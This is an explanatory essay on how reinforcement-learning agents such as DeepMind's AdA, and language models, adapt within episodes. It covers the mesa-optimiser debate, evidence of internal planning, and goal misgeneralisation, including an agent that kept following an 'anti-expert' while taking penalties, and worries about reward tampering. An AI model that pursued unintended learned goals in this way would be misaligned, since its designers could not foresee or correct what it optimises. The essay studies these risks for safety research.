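Early language models did not explore reliably either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all released by 2023, without extra training. They described the five-button machine in a prompt, listed the results so far and asked for the next choice. They varied the prompt, for example by hinting that the model should explore or letting it reason in words before answering.

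With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like Greedy. In more than 60% of its games of 500 presses, it stopped pressing the best button early on and never went back to it. Other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often.

GPT-4 did well only when it had the hint to explore, room to reason, and a summary, calculated by a separate program, of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. It then earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling. When the researchers replaced the summary with the raw list of results, GPT-4 failed again. It seems that GPT-4 could choose sensibly from summarized results but couldn't reliably summarize them itself.

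These results come from models that are now more than three years old. They remain useful because they show what text prediction, followed by the light training of that period, had and hadn't produced by the time AdA appeared. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggested that further training might be necessary for harder settings, and other groups have since tried such training with an objective like AdA's.

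### ORBIT: five training games, two new ones

Lin and colleagues, who rewarded language models for their total successes over three trials, call their method ORBIT. They trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, on five games:

- Minesweeper, with hidden mines
- Hangman and Wordle, with a hidden word
- Blackjack, with an unknown order of cards
- rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed but unknown habits.

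The hidden part stays the same for all three trials, and the prompt tells the model that it is facing the same task repeatedly and should use what it has learned.

For each task, the model plays four separate episodes, and training makes the choices in the more successful ones more likely. The model gets no extra reward for exploring. The run lasted only 100 updates, far less training than AdA had, but the model started with everything it had learned from text.

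Lin and colleagues then tested it on two games that were not in this training. In Maze, the player sees only the four neighbouring squares and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, the player has three guesses at a three-digit code made from the digits 1 to 6 without repeats. There are 120 possible codes, so a player will often need clues from one trial to succeed in the next.

The main comparison uses the model with 8 billion weights. "Ordinary reinforcement" means training on the same five games, with each trial rewarded separately.

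| Success rate in the third trial | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| After ordinary reinforcement | 45% | 21% |
| After ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

In Mastermind, ordinary reinforcement learning left the model slightly worse in the third trial than it had been before training, while ORBIT more than doubled its success. Both methods used the same games and starting model, so this is good evidence that rewarding several trials together helps. In Maze, though, ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement.

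The ORBIT model with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI released in December 2025 that is far more capable in general. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Larger ORBIT models improved most in the third trial. To compare sizes, the researchers picked the version from each training run that had the highest third-trial success on the test games, which somewhat inflates these results.

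The researchers also counted how many new states the 8-billion-parameter model visited after a failure. In the second trial, the untrained model visited 1.64 on average, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement 4.11, and the ORBIT model 4.69, so most of the increase came from ordinary reinforcement. Trying something else after a failure also gives up no reward, because repeating the failed route would have earned nothing.

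The 14-billion-parameter model did best in the third trial, but its first-trial success could be lower than that of smaller models. This hints at a sacrifice of early success, and Lin and colleagues read it as a sign that larger models may use the first trial to gather information. It may equally be a side effect of selecting versions of the model by their third-trial performance.

ORBIT's test games differ more from its training games than AdA's generated test tasks do from its training tasks. But the prompts explain how each game works, and the model had surely seen text about mazes and Mastermind. It has to discover a particular map or code, whereas AdA often has to discover what the objects do. The experiments also used only five training games, and Lin and colleagues stopped at three trials because the context was limited to about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text).

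### LaMer: a worse first trial and a better third

The clearest sign of a sacrifice in a language model comes from LaMer, a slightly earlier system. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built it on a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. It too gets up to three trials at a task, and the episode ends as soon as it succeeds. After a failed trial, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next, and training rewards the reflection according to how well the next trial goes. Each trial further ahead counts for 60% as much as the one before it.

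The table shows how often LaMer and the best ordinary reinforcement learning method in the paper succeeded within one, two and three trials.

| Game | Training | One trial | Two trials | Three trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
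| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, a simulated shopping site, LaMer starts lower and finishes much higher, like the player in the example who tests the unknown option. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with no hidden information to discover, LaMer's first trial is no worse. These results fit the idea that the model gives up some early success to learn.

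Less training on first trials could explain LaMer's lower first-trial scores almost as well. For each task, ordinary training used 24 separate first trials, while LaMer used eight series of up to three trials, so LaMer had only a third as many first trials to learn from. To help decide between the explanations, researchers could repeat the test that DeepMind ran on AdA, telling the model that it has only one trial and checking whether its first-trial success goes up.

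LaMer also provides some evidence on whether discounting made AdA shortsighted. It varied the weight on later trials and got the best results with a factor of about 0.9 in Minesweeper, but about 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop. AdA's discount factor could therefore have been right for some XLand tasks and too low for others.

LaMer's reflections also helped. It succeeded within three trials on 80.5% of Minesweeper tasks when its context contained only its own reflections, compared with 69.5% when it contained only the raw record of earlier trials. Reflections alone also worked better than the two together. GPT-4 had needed someone else's summary to handle five buttons, whereas this much smaller model learned to write a useful one itself. Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer on two kinds of household task left out of its training. It succeeded on 81.0% and 50.2% of them, compared with 58.1% and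 36.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Each of these language-model experiments explained the game in advance, but the prompt in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives almost no information beyond the fact that this is a game and the goal is to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, press an undo button or select a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has to work out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

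Each game is a series of levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers built 135 games, of which 25 are public, and tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games. To check this, they wrote a program that solved two games at once. If it was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar. In XLand, by comparison, all tasks share one small set of relations and objects.

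Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-quoted statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves them all. For each level, the designers ranked the players who completed it by number of actions and used the middle player's count (the third of four or five) as the human baseline.

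The score for a level is the square of a ratio, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline:

$$S=\left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the AI used}}\right)^2.$$

If the baseline is 20 actions, an AI that uses 40 scores 25% and one that uses 100 scores 4%. Thinking does not lower the score, since only actions in the game count. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls the squared ratio a penalty on exploration, but the baseline includes people's exploratory actions, so the penalty applies to exploring more than a person would.

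The rule can even reward a player for using extra actions early to learn how the game works, because later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A player that takes twice the baseline number of actions on the first level loses 5% of the game's total. If what it learns lets it finish the last level at the baseline instead of 1.5 times the baseline, it gains almost 19%. But a total score doesn't show whether a model did this.

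At launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

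The November figures for the standard setup come from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize for the GPT-6.2 Astra figure. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. Its entry for GPT-6 matches the figure from the adapted setup, so the 97.7% probably comes from that setup too.

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none, but never above 62.7% with the standard one. Similarly, The Decoder attributed GPT-5.6's low score to a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action. AdA also depends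 on memory carried between trials.

On the adapted setup, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a frontier model had worked out how a game behaved, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more exploratory actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra kept notes on object positions, rules and planned moves in a shorthand it made up as it played.

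### AdA beside the models of 2026

Discovery through action no longer separates AdA from language models. In ARC-AGI-3, players must discover the goal, which AdA is always given, as well as the rules, and the best language models now do this with fewer actions than people. When DeepMind presented AdA, it was reasonable to think that training on reward produced this ability and that language models lacked it. Language models could follow examples that a person had chosen, but they soon proved unreliable on a machine with five buttons.

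That success doesn't show that predicting text is enough. Developers now also train these models heavily with reinforcement learning. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that, as of March 2026, models without the added reasoning did poorly even on its first benchmark, from 2019. Laboratories may also have trained later models on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation tries to guard against but can't rule out. Those models would then be facing new games of a kind they had practised, which is closer to what AdA did on its generated test tasks.

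AdA's problem is still harder in some respects. ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player, so a model can reason at length before each action and perhaps infer what AdA would have to learn by trying. AdA has to act in real time, steering, gripping and carrying objects while it finds out what they do. It also learned to do this without any text. The comparison with ARC-AGI-3 is therefore weak evidence of which method learns better from the same starting point.

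The newer results make AdA less of an exception than it might seem on the question of whether agents give up immediate reward to gain information. Astra takes few actions, which shows that it gets a lot out of each one, but not that it ever chose a worse action to learn from it. LaMer's weaker first trials may reflect such a choice or may reflect less practice. Both AdA and the language models clearly learn from what they try, but whether they choose what to try to help in later trials is still an open question.

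## Is there an optimiser inside the network?

AdA might choose its actions by comparing several possibilities and taking the one with the best expected result, or it might react to what is in its memory without comparing anything. Either kind of network could improve over a few trials. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because a network that searches for ways to reach a goal may find some that its designers never saw in training.

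### What counts as an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Outer training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that bring more reward. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

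Under this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the cap's designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

Behavior alone can't always show whether a network is an optimiser, even in the game with two levers, where one pays nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Suppose one network keeps a running score. It adds a point whenever the left lever pays or the right one doesn't, subtracts a point otherwise, and pulls left when the score is above zero. Before every pull, a second network works out how likely each lever is to be the good one, calculates how many coins to expect from the rest of the game after pulling left and after pulling right, and takes the better option. If they break ties in the same way, the two networks make the same choices, and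 no player can do better on average. Yet only the second network is an optimiser by this definition, because it compares expected coins.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the two 2016 papers that introduced AdA's kind of training, and call this research the closest to producing learned optimisers of any that existed in 2019. They report only that the researchers behind those papers claim the networks run an internal learning procedure, although a footnote cites *RL²* as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. They also warn that it would be difficult to tell whether a given network is an optimiser, because nobody has a precise general definition of one and neural networks are hard to interpret.

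The definition counts ordinary learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible parameters and improve them, which makes adaptation a borderline case. A network would qualify if it adjusted something like parameters in its activations to reduce some measure of error, but not if it only recorded which pair of objects had vanished.

### Why varied tasks might produce one

Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when outer training would favour a learned optimiser. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training supplies *P* bits in total, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation that each require a completely different policy. Training can spend all its bits on preparing for these situations in advance. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on a network that supplies *x* bits itself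 whenever it meets a situation. The best choice of *x* is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose training supplies a million bits, and building a network that can supply 10 bits by itself uses 100,000 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, preparation alone gives 100,000 bits for each, while a network with this ability gets 90,000 + 10 = 90,010, so the ability isn't worth building. With 100,000 kinds of situation, preparation alone gives 10 bits for each, and the network with the ability gets 9 + 10 = 19.

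This model gives a good reason for AdA to adapt, but is little help in determining whether AdA does so by searching. It seems to predict a learned optimiser because the training pool contained 500,000 games, but XLand's tasks don't require completely different policies, since walking, lifting and not repeating a mistake are useful in almost all of them. The model also counts every bit of information the network supplies, however the network produces it. In Three Spheres Jumbled, for example, a player that just remembers which spheres it has tried is also narrowing down the possibilities.

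If training favours compact solutions, it may produce a general procedure for finding a path even if it only ever uses one long maze, because the procedure takes less space to store than a list of every turn. Similarly, a method for working out how rules fit together would take less space than the solutions to 500,000 games. Hubinger and colleagues expect a limit on running time to have the opposite effect, because search is slower than ready-made reactions. AdA has to act 7.5 times a second, with the same small amount of computation each time. However, memory makes search easier by letting a network store intermediate results. Together, these arguments don't predict whether AdA contains an optimiser.

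### The dispute of 2020

In 2020, Adam Scholl wrote up an interview with Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and one of the researchers behind *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Botvinick recalled that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside the group's recurrent network, apparently to their surprise. On this account, the only requirements for such an algorithm to emerge are a system with memory, reinforcement learning to set its weights, and a series of similar tasks. Scholl considered the algorithm a fairly clear example of a learned optimiser, and tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce them.

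The best support for this view is how much the inner procedure can differ from the outer one. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a network with a learning rate of 0.00005, so each result changed the weights very slightly. After they froze the weights, the network adjusted its choices at rates orders of magnitude higher, and about 37% of its units tracked how unstable the odds were, although the researchers had programmed neither behaviour.

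Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory predicts the result, because under partial observability the best policy depends on what the agent has observed so far. A network playing a bandit chooses a lever based on which has paid, just as a network playing Pong moves the paddle based on where the ball is. Shah accepted that one could call the bandit player a learning algorithm, but he considered the finding practically no evidence that the weights encode a search. If "learned optimiser" only means a policy that improves while its weights stay fixed, any intelligent agent trained by reinforcement will be one. Hubinger also disagreed with Scholl's interpretation.

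Shah's argument applies equally to AdA. Tasks with hidden rules, such as the Same Signature set, require a policy that uses its experience, so in theory a well-trained agent with a memory should improve its scores, as AdA does.

Still, theory describes the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The small transformer that played Alchemy also had a memory and was trained by reinforcement learning, yet it barely adapted. AdA's success therefore showed that training can produce an agent that adapts in a complicated world, but it didn't show how the network does so.

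Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought search was too narrow a test. He distinguished search from control, in which a system steers towards a result without considering alternatives, as a thermostat does. A system that only controls seems less worrying than one that plans using a model of the world. But Demski argued that a learned reinforcement learning procedure is far more capable than a thermostat even if it never searches, because it can adapt to new situations and come up with new behavior.

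Demski first called Scholl's example significant evidence for learned optimisers, but after Shah's criticism he considered it only a small amount of evidence. He kept the broader argument, which he illustrated with the weather. A system that has learned that rain always lasts two days is just a good model. If the length of rainy spells varies, and the pattern behind them drifts over time, a good model has to keep adjusting to recent days. With enough variation, the model starts to look like a general learning algorithm, although it never clearly becomes one at any particular point. Demski expected future systems to move further in this direction.

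With one set of weights, AdA adapts to hidden rules, unfamiliar terrain and another player, a much wider range than the bandit-playing agents handled. If Demski is right, this range matters for safety whether or not AdA searches. He also asked why people saw a possible inner optimiser in a reinforcement learning agent but not in GPT-3, which also improves with its weights fixed. He saw no reason why an inner learner should be more goal-directed in one than in the other.

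This disagreement is partly about words, but search and control also have different consequences. A controller has to meet a new situation and react to it, often by trial and error, while a system that searches with a good model of the world can find an unusual solution before it has tried anything. Evidence of that kind of planning would count against Shah's simpler explanation.

### A network that seemed to plan

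Neuroscientists use a game called the two-step task to test whether an animal or person plans. The player first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to situation X and action B usually leads to situation Y, but sometimes each leads to the other situation. X and Y have different probabilities of giving a reward, and these probabilities change from time to time. In the version used by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, each action leads to its usual situation 80% of the time.

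The unusual cases distinguish two kinds of learner. Suppose the player chooses A, ends up in Y by chance, and gets a reward. A "model-free" learner only connects actions with rewards, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A "model-based" learner also considers where actions lead. It switches to B, because the reward suggests that Y is currently good and B is more likely to lead there.

| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
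|---|---|---|
| Reaches X, reward | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Reaches X, no reward | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Reaches Y, reward | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Reaches Y, no reward | Switches to B | Repeats A |

The researchers trained a recurrent network on this game with a model-free algorithm, then froze its weights. In all eight training runs, the network behaved like the model-based learner, as rats and people usually do. The researchers also examined one trained network's prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and the reward it got. A model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in these errors, and a model-free one for practically none.

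A player can fill in the table's right-hand column without planning, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that model-free training can produce a network that plans. The player can choose A after X gives a reward or Y doesn't, and B after Y gives a reward or X doesn't. None of these four fixed reactions involves imagining what an action will lead to. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan had already used simulations to show that model-free strategies can pass for model-based ones in this kind of task. After a similar experiment in 2016, Wang and colleagues suspected that their own network worked this way.

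The 2018 paper tried to exclude this explanation. It measured how the results of the last five trials influenced each choice, found a pattern like the one in rats, and concluded that this ruled out a model-free alternative. But a network can use older results without planning.

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, compared several explanations using networks they had trained on the same kind of task. Model-based and "latent-state" algorithms both fitted the networks' choices well overall. Latent-state algorithms keep an estimate of the game's hidden condition (here, whether X or Y is currently better) and choose accordingly. But only the latent-state algorithm predicted the right probabilities for the networks' choices from one trial to the next, and its match became closer with more training.

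Their result comes from a conference poster about one small game, but it considerably weakens the case for planning. A latent-state player stores what it has inferred and already has a suitable action for each possibility. It is closer to the network that keeps a running score than to the one that compares expected coins.

The game is also too simple to require anything more, since it has only two hidden conditions. Wang and colleagues thought that more varied training might lead to more explicit planning. They pointed to recurrent networks trained on random mazes, which had learned to approximate dynamic programming, a method that calculates the value of each place from the values of its neighbours. They expected networks like theirs to fall somewhere between model-free and model-based learning. If they are right, AdA's varied tasks make planning more likely than the two-step game does,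 but we can't infer from the game's results that AdA plans.

Researchers are still working out what these networks learn, even in the simplest settings. *Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks* (2026) studies machines with two levers and linked odds, much like those in the 2016 experiments. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* fits very small networks to the choices that animals and people make, so that researchers can infer the strategy from how the network's few activations change. It does the same for agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning. AdA's transformer is far larger, so this kind of analysis would be much harder.

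### Learning algorithms that fit inside a transformer

Another line of research starts from a known learning algorithm and asks whether a transformer could run it. Take a prompt that pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks for the partner of 3. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, can solve this with the guess *y* = *wx*. It starts with *w* = 0 and repeatedly corrects *w* according to the errors on the examples:

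$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\sum_i (y_i-wx_i)\,x_i.$$

With a step size η of 0.1, *w* goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. The answer for 3 goes from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6.

After the first correction, the answer for any input *x* is

$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x).$$

A simplified attention layer can calculate this directly. It multiplies the current input by each stored input to measure how well they match, then adds up the stored answers, each weighted by how well its input matches. Additional layers can make further corrections. The transformer's weights stay fixed, and *w* exists only implicitly in the activations.

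Johannes von Oswald and others developed this idea for small transformers. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) cites their work among the results showing that trained transformers can carry out versions of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Liang and Lai consider it fairly well settled which algorithms transformers run on problems with given answers.

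By Hubinger's definition, a transformer that repeatedly corrected *w* in this way would be a learned optimiser, with the error on the examples as its objective. It would be a very limited one, because it could only search for a better value of *w*. The sum in its first layer can also be described without an objective, as a mixture of remembered answers in which better matches count for more. The case for gradient descent is stronger if several layers in a row make the right corrections. Even then, small transformers trained on number problems are weak evidence about how a large language model uses a prompt.

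Several papers from 2026 extend the idea to reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask what learning process AdA and similar agents run with their weights fixed. They prove that each layer of a suitably built transformer can perform one round of temporal-difference learning, the kind of value update that *One for All* also built into a transformer. Their proof includes softmax, the function that turns attention matches into positive weights that add up to one. Practical transformers use softmax, but most earlier proofs of this kind left it out.

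*Beyond Linear Attention* also proves that these weights are among the best for a particular training objective, as the context and the number of layers grow without limit. The proof covers only transformers in which every layer has the same weights and most of those weights are zero. In the paper's experiments, a three-layer network learned weights similar to the constructed ones, but the experimenters had set some weights in advance so that the network couldn't overwrite its inputs.

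The proof that the predictions become accurate also requires that nearly all of each situation's attention goes to earlier occurrences of the same situation. That share must exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 99.5% when the discount factor γ is 0.99. This condition suits a small set of recurring situations, but AdA's camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice.

This transformer also only predicts how much reward a fixed policy will earn and doesn't choose actions. Liang and Lai extend this work to algorithms that improve the policy. They show that a single simplified attention layer can perform the updates of SARSA, which learns the value of each action in each situation, and of actor-critic, which adjusts a policy using value predictions.

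However, Liang and Lai's layer receives the policy's current parameters as part of its input and returns new ones. A separate program then uses the new parameters to act and gather more experience. Liang and Lai also trained the layer to copy the updates of a teacher that ran the algorithm. They prove that this training converges if it starts close enough to the right weights. The proof doesn't apply to AdA's training, because AdA learned from reward and its teacher showed it actions rather than updates.

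Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out the same distinction in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*. It is not very surprising that a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm resembles one. The resemblance is more surprising in a network trained only to act well or predict rewards, and far fewer proofs cover that case.

These papers all show that some set of weights would make a transformer run a familiar algorithm, which answers the objection that a network with fixed weights couldn't do so. They don't show that AdA's training found such weights. It might equally have found a mixture of shortcuts that works well in XLand but doesn't match any known algorithm.

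The proofs do suggest a limit on how many steps AdA could carry out in sequence. In the constructions without written steps, each layer makes one correction. The network in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* has a single layer, but it writes down each new estimate and reads it back, so it can keep making corrections. AdA has only six transformer blocks and can't write down intermediate estimates. It could still compare many options in parallel, but it couldn't search through long sequences of moves one after another, as a chess program does.

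### Looking inside trained networks

The most direct evidence of search comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In 2025, Thomas Bush and others examined a recurrent network trained to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. They could predict from its activations where it would push the boxes many moves later. When they changed these activations, the network followed the changed plan. The way it formed plans also resembled a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets.

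This network comes close to meeting Hubinger's definition, although a plan in the activations is easier to find than an explicit objective. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce internal planning in a network that nobody designed to plan. But it had three advantages that AdA lacks: it could see the whole board, its units were arranged in a grid like the board's squares, and it could run several rounds of calculation before each move. Sokoban also rewards planning far more than most XLand tasks do, because its rules are known and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

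A group led by Can Demircan found related evidence in Llama 3, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. When they gave it simple reinforcement learning tasks, some of its activations closely matched the errors used in temporal-difference learning, and changing those activations affected the model's estimates of how good its options were. Training a model to predict text can therefore produce at least part of a reinforcement learning algorithm, which supports Demski's doubts about treating GPT-3 and reward-trained agents as different in kind. But an error signal does not show that the model searches through plans, since a player that only keeps running averages of its rewards also needs one.

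No comparable study of AdA seems to have been published. The Adaptive Agents Team analysed AdA's scores and its paths through the tasks, but these can't show whether the network is searching or using a well-trained set of reactions. AdA's learning algorithm, Muesli, doesn't show this either, because AdA doesn't use Muesli's model to search when it plays.

DeepMind has also developed learning algorithms that are easier to locate. In 2025, a group led by Junhyuk Oh described in *Nature* a reinforcement learning rule that a computer had discovered from the experience of many agents. The rule is a separate component that changes the weights of the agents that use it, and researchers can apply it to a different agent. AdA adapts by changing only its activations, using the same weights that handle vision and movement, and nobody can extract its method of adapting or write it down.

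AdA's behavior offers one hint of planning. It did well on many held-out tasks at the first attempt, even though such tasks often require the player to trigger several rules in order. AdA has to use the rules it can read, which give it a partial model of the world. It might be working backwards from the goal, through the rule that creates the goal object, to the objects it needs first. But it may instead have learned a simpler habit, such as fetching any object that appears in a rule and isn't a distractor.

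Someone with access to AdA could test this the way researchers tested the Sokoban network. Suppose two visible rules both produce the goal object, and the ingredients for one are closer. If AdA compares the two routes, its activations should contain an estimate for each before it moves, including the one it doesn't take. Changing those activations so that the longer route looks shorter should then make AdA take the longer route. If the activations represented only the next object to fetch, AdA could still be a very good learner, but there would be little reason to call it an optimiser in Hubinger's sense.

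## What does the learned algorithm pursue?

AdA improves over several trials whether it searches through plans or only has a well-trained set of reactions. Either way, we can ask what result it pursues as it improves. Here, an agent pursues a result if it keeps bringing that result about when circumstances change, even though it has the skill to do something else.

The answer matters because a system that keeps learning after training can get steadily better at something its designers did not intend, while nobody is correcting its weights. A network that can't adapt, by contrast, usually gets stuck in an unfamiliar situation. Hubinger and colleagues worried about unintended goals mainly in learned optimisers, whose objective may differ from the one used in outer training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the problem can arise without any internal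 search.

### Stated goal, observed reward or habit

AdA might pursue the goal encoded in its input, such as holding a yellow cube, or the reward from the previous step, which it also receives as input. Or it might pursue neither and just repeat habits that usually worked in training, such as lifting any object that looks useful.

XLand gives reward exactly when the goal is true, so a policy that keeps the goal true for as long as possible gets the same total reward as a policy that makes the reward as large as possible. This holds in all 25 billion tasks in the pool, so more training of the same kind wouldn't favour either policy.

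In its first attempts, AdA often heads for the right objects before it has received any reward, which shows that it uses the encoded goal. This doesn't show whether it pursues the goal or the reward, because an agent that pursued reward would use the goal as its best clue to where reward will come from, and an agent that pursued the goal would use reward as a sign that it had succeeded. For example, it may be easier to tell from the reward than from a small camera image whether two objects are within a metre of each other.

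What the learned algorithm pursues affects which safeguards designers should prioritise. In the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, one commenter argues that if agents optimise for reward, the reward function needs much better protection against tampering. If they pursue the stated goal, designers should worry more about how they describe it. If they follow habits, the main protection is more varied training.

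### Stating one goal and rewarding another

An experimenter could tell the candidates apart by rewarding something other than the encoded goal. Suppose the encoded goal is to hold a yellow cube, but the environment gives reward for holding a black sphere. Both objects are in plain view on opposite sides of the starting point, and there are no production rules, so AdA can fetch either one.

AdA might never touch the sphere on its own, so the experimenter controls its body in the first trial, as DeepMind did for the demonstrations. AdA's memory then records ten seconds of holding the cube without reward and ten seconds of holding the sphere with reward. AdA plays the next five trials alone. Each trial lasts 20 seconds, so AdA can still directly access the whole first trial in memory when it first has to choose.

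The experimenter would also run the reverse case and swap the positions of the objects between episodes. The candidates then predict different choices:

| What AdA pursues | Goal: cube. Reward: sphere | Goal: sphere. Reward: cube |
|---|---|---|
| The stated goal | Cube | Sphere |
| The observed reward | Sphere | Cube |
| A habit of going left | Whichever is on the left | Whichever is on the left |

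The later trials matter most, because an agent that pursues reward might need a few failures before it stops following the stated goal. An agent that pursues the goal itself should still be fetching the cube in the sixth trial.

If the agent put the cube down, the result would be hard to interpret. In training, a missing reward always meant that the goal was not yet true, so even an agent that pursues the goal might respond to a zero by trying something else, as if it had the wrong object. Rewarding the cube on half of the steps and the sphere on all of them would reduce this problem, because the agent would get regular evidence that the cube counts but would still get more reward from the sphere.

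The Bayesian account can't predict the outcome, because a task in which the goal and the reward don't match has probability zero in AdA's training. Two separately trained copies of AdA might behave differently. Shah and colleagues note that when several policies do equally well in training, random factors such as the starting weights can affect which one emerges. DeepMind trained five copies of a smaller agent and found that their scores were close, but the copies could still differ in what they pursue, so the experimenter should test several.

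### An agent that ignored its rewards

DeepMind reported no such test for AdA, but Shah and colleagues describe a similar one on another DeepMind agent. That agent also moves through a 3D world, and its inputs include its past reward. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, gaining reward for a correct visit and losing reward for a wrong one.

In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. It received no reward for the following itself, although an extra training signal taught it to predict where the partner was.

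The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in one of the worst possible orders. The agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though its inputs contained the evidence that it was going wrong, and it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its skills were intact, since it still avoided obstacles and kept up with its partner.

This test separates habit from observed reward, and the network followed habit. The grid-world network did the same in a simpler setting when it kept collecting hearts after they had begun to reduce its score. Neither network had ever needed to use its rewards to override its habit, because the partner had always been right and hearts had always added points.

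AdA's stated goal has also always been right, and AdA can act on it, as with the partner, before any reward arrives. By analogy, AdA would probably keep fetching the yellow cube in the conflict test for at least several trials. But this is a guess based on two other agents, neither of which was given a description of its goal. AdA also had far more practice at changing its behavior after a failure, although in training it only had to change its method, never its goal.

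### The yellow cube

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* contains only one hint that AdA acts from habit. When the goal was a yellow cube on the right, AdA tended to go left to a black cube, which earned no reward. It did better in the task where the black cube was the goal. A demonstration removed this bias.

Pursuing either the stated goal or the reward should have led AdA away from the black cube after the first failure, so for a few trials a tendency from training outweighed both. The tendency wasn't permanent, since AdA's disadvantage in the yellow task appeared mainly when it had few trials.

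However, AdA may have been pursuing the yellow cube and looking in the wrong place. The cube is out of sight at the fork, so an agent that has lost track of it must guess which way to go. AdA's habit would then be about where to look rather than what to look for. Keeping both cubes in view at the fork would test this. If AdA still went to the black one, forgetting where the yellow one was could not explain the choice.

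The demonstration doesn't settle the question either, because it gave AdA the route, a view of the yellow cube at the end, and the reward for holding it. An agent could use any of these to overcome the habit.

### The argument over reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In his example, a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the press, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot has no reason to care about the button unless thoughts about the button were already helping to produce its behavior.

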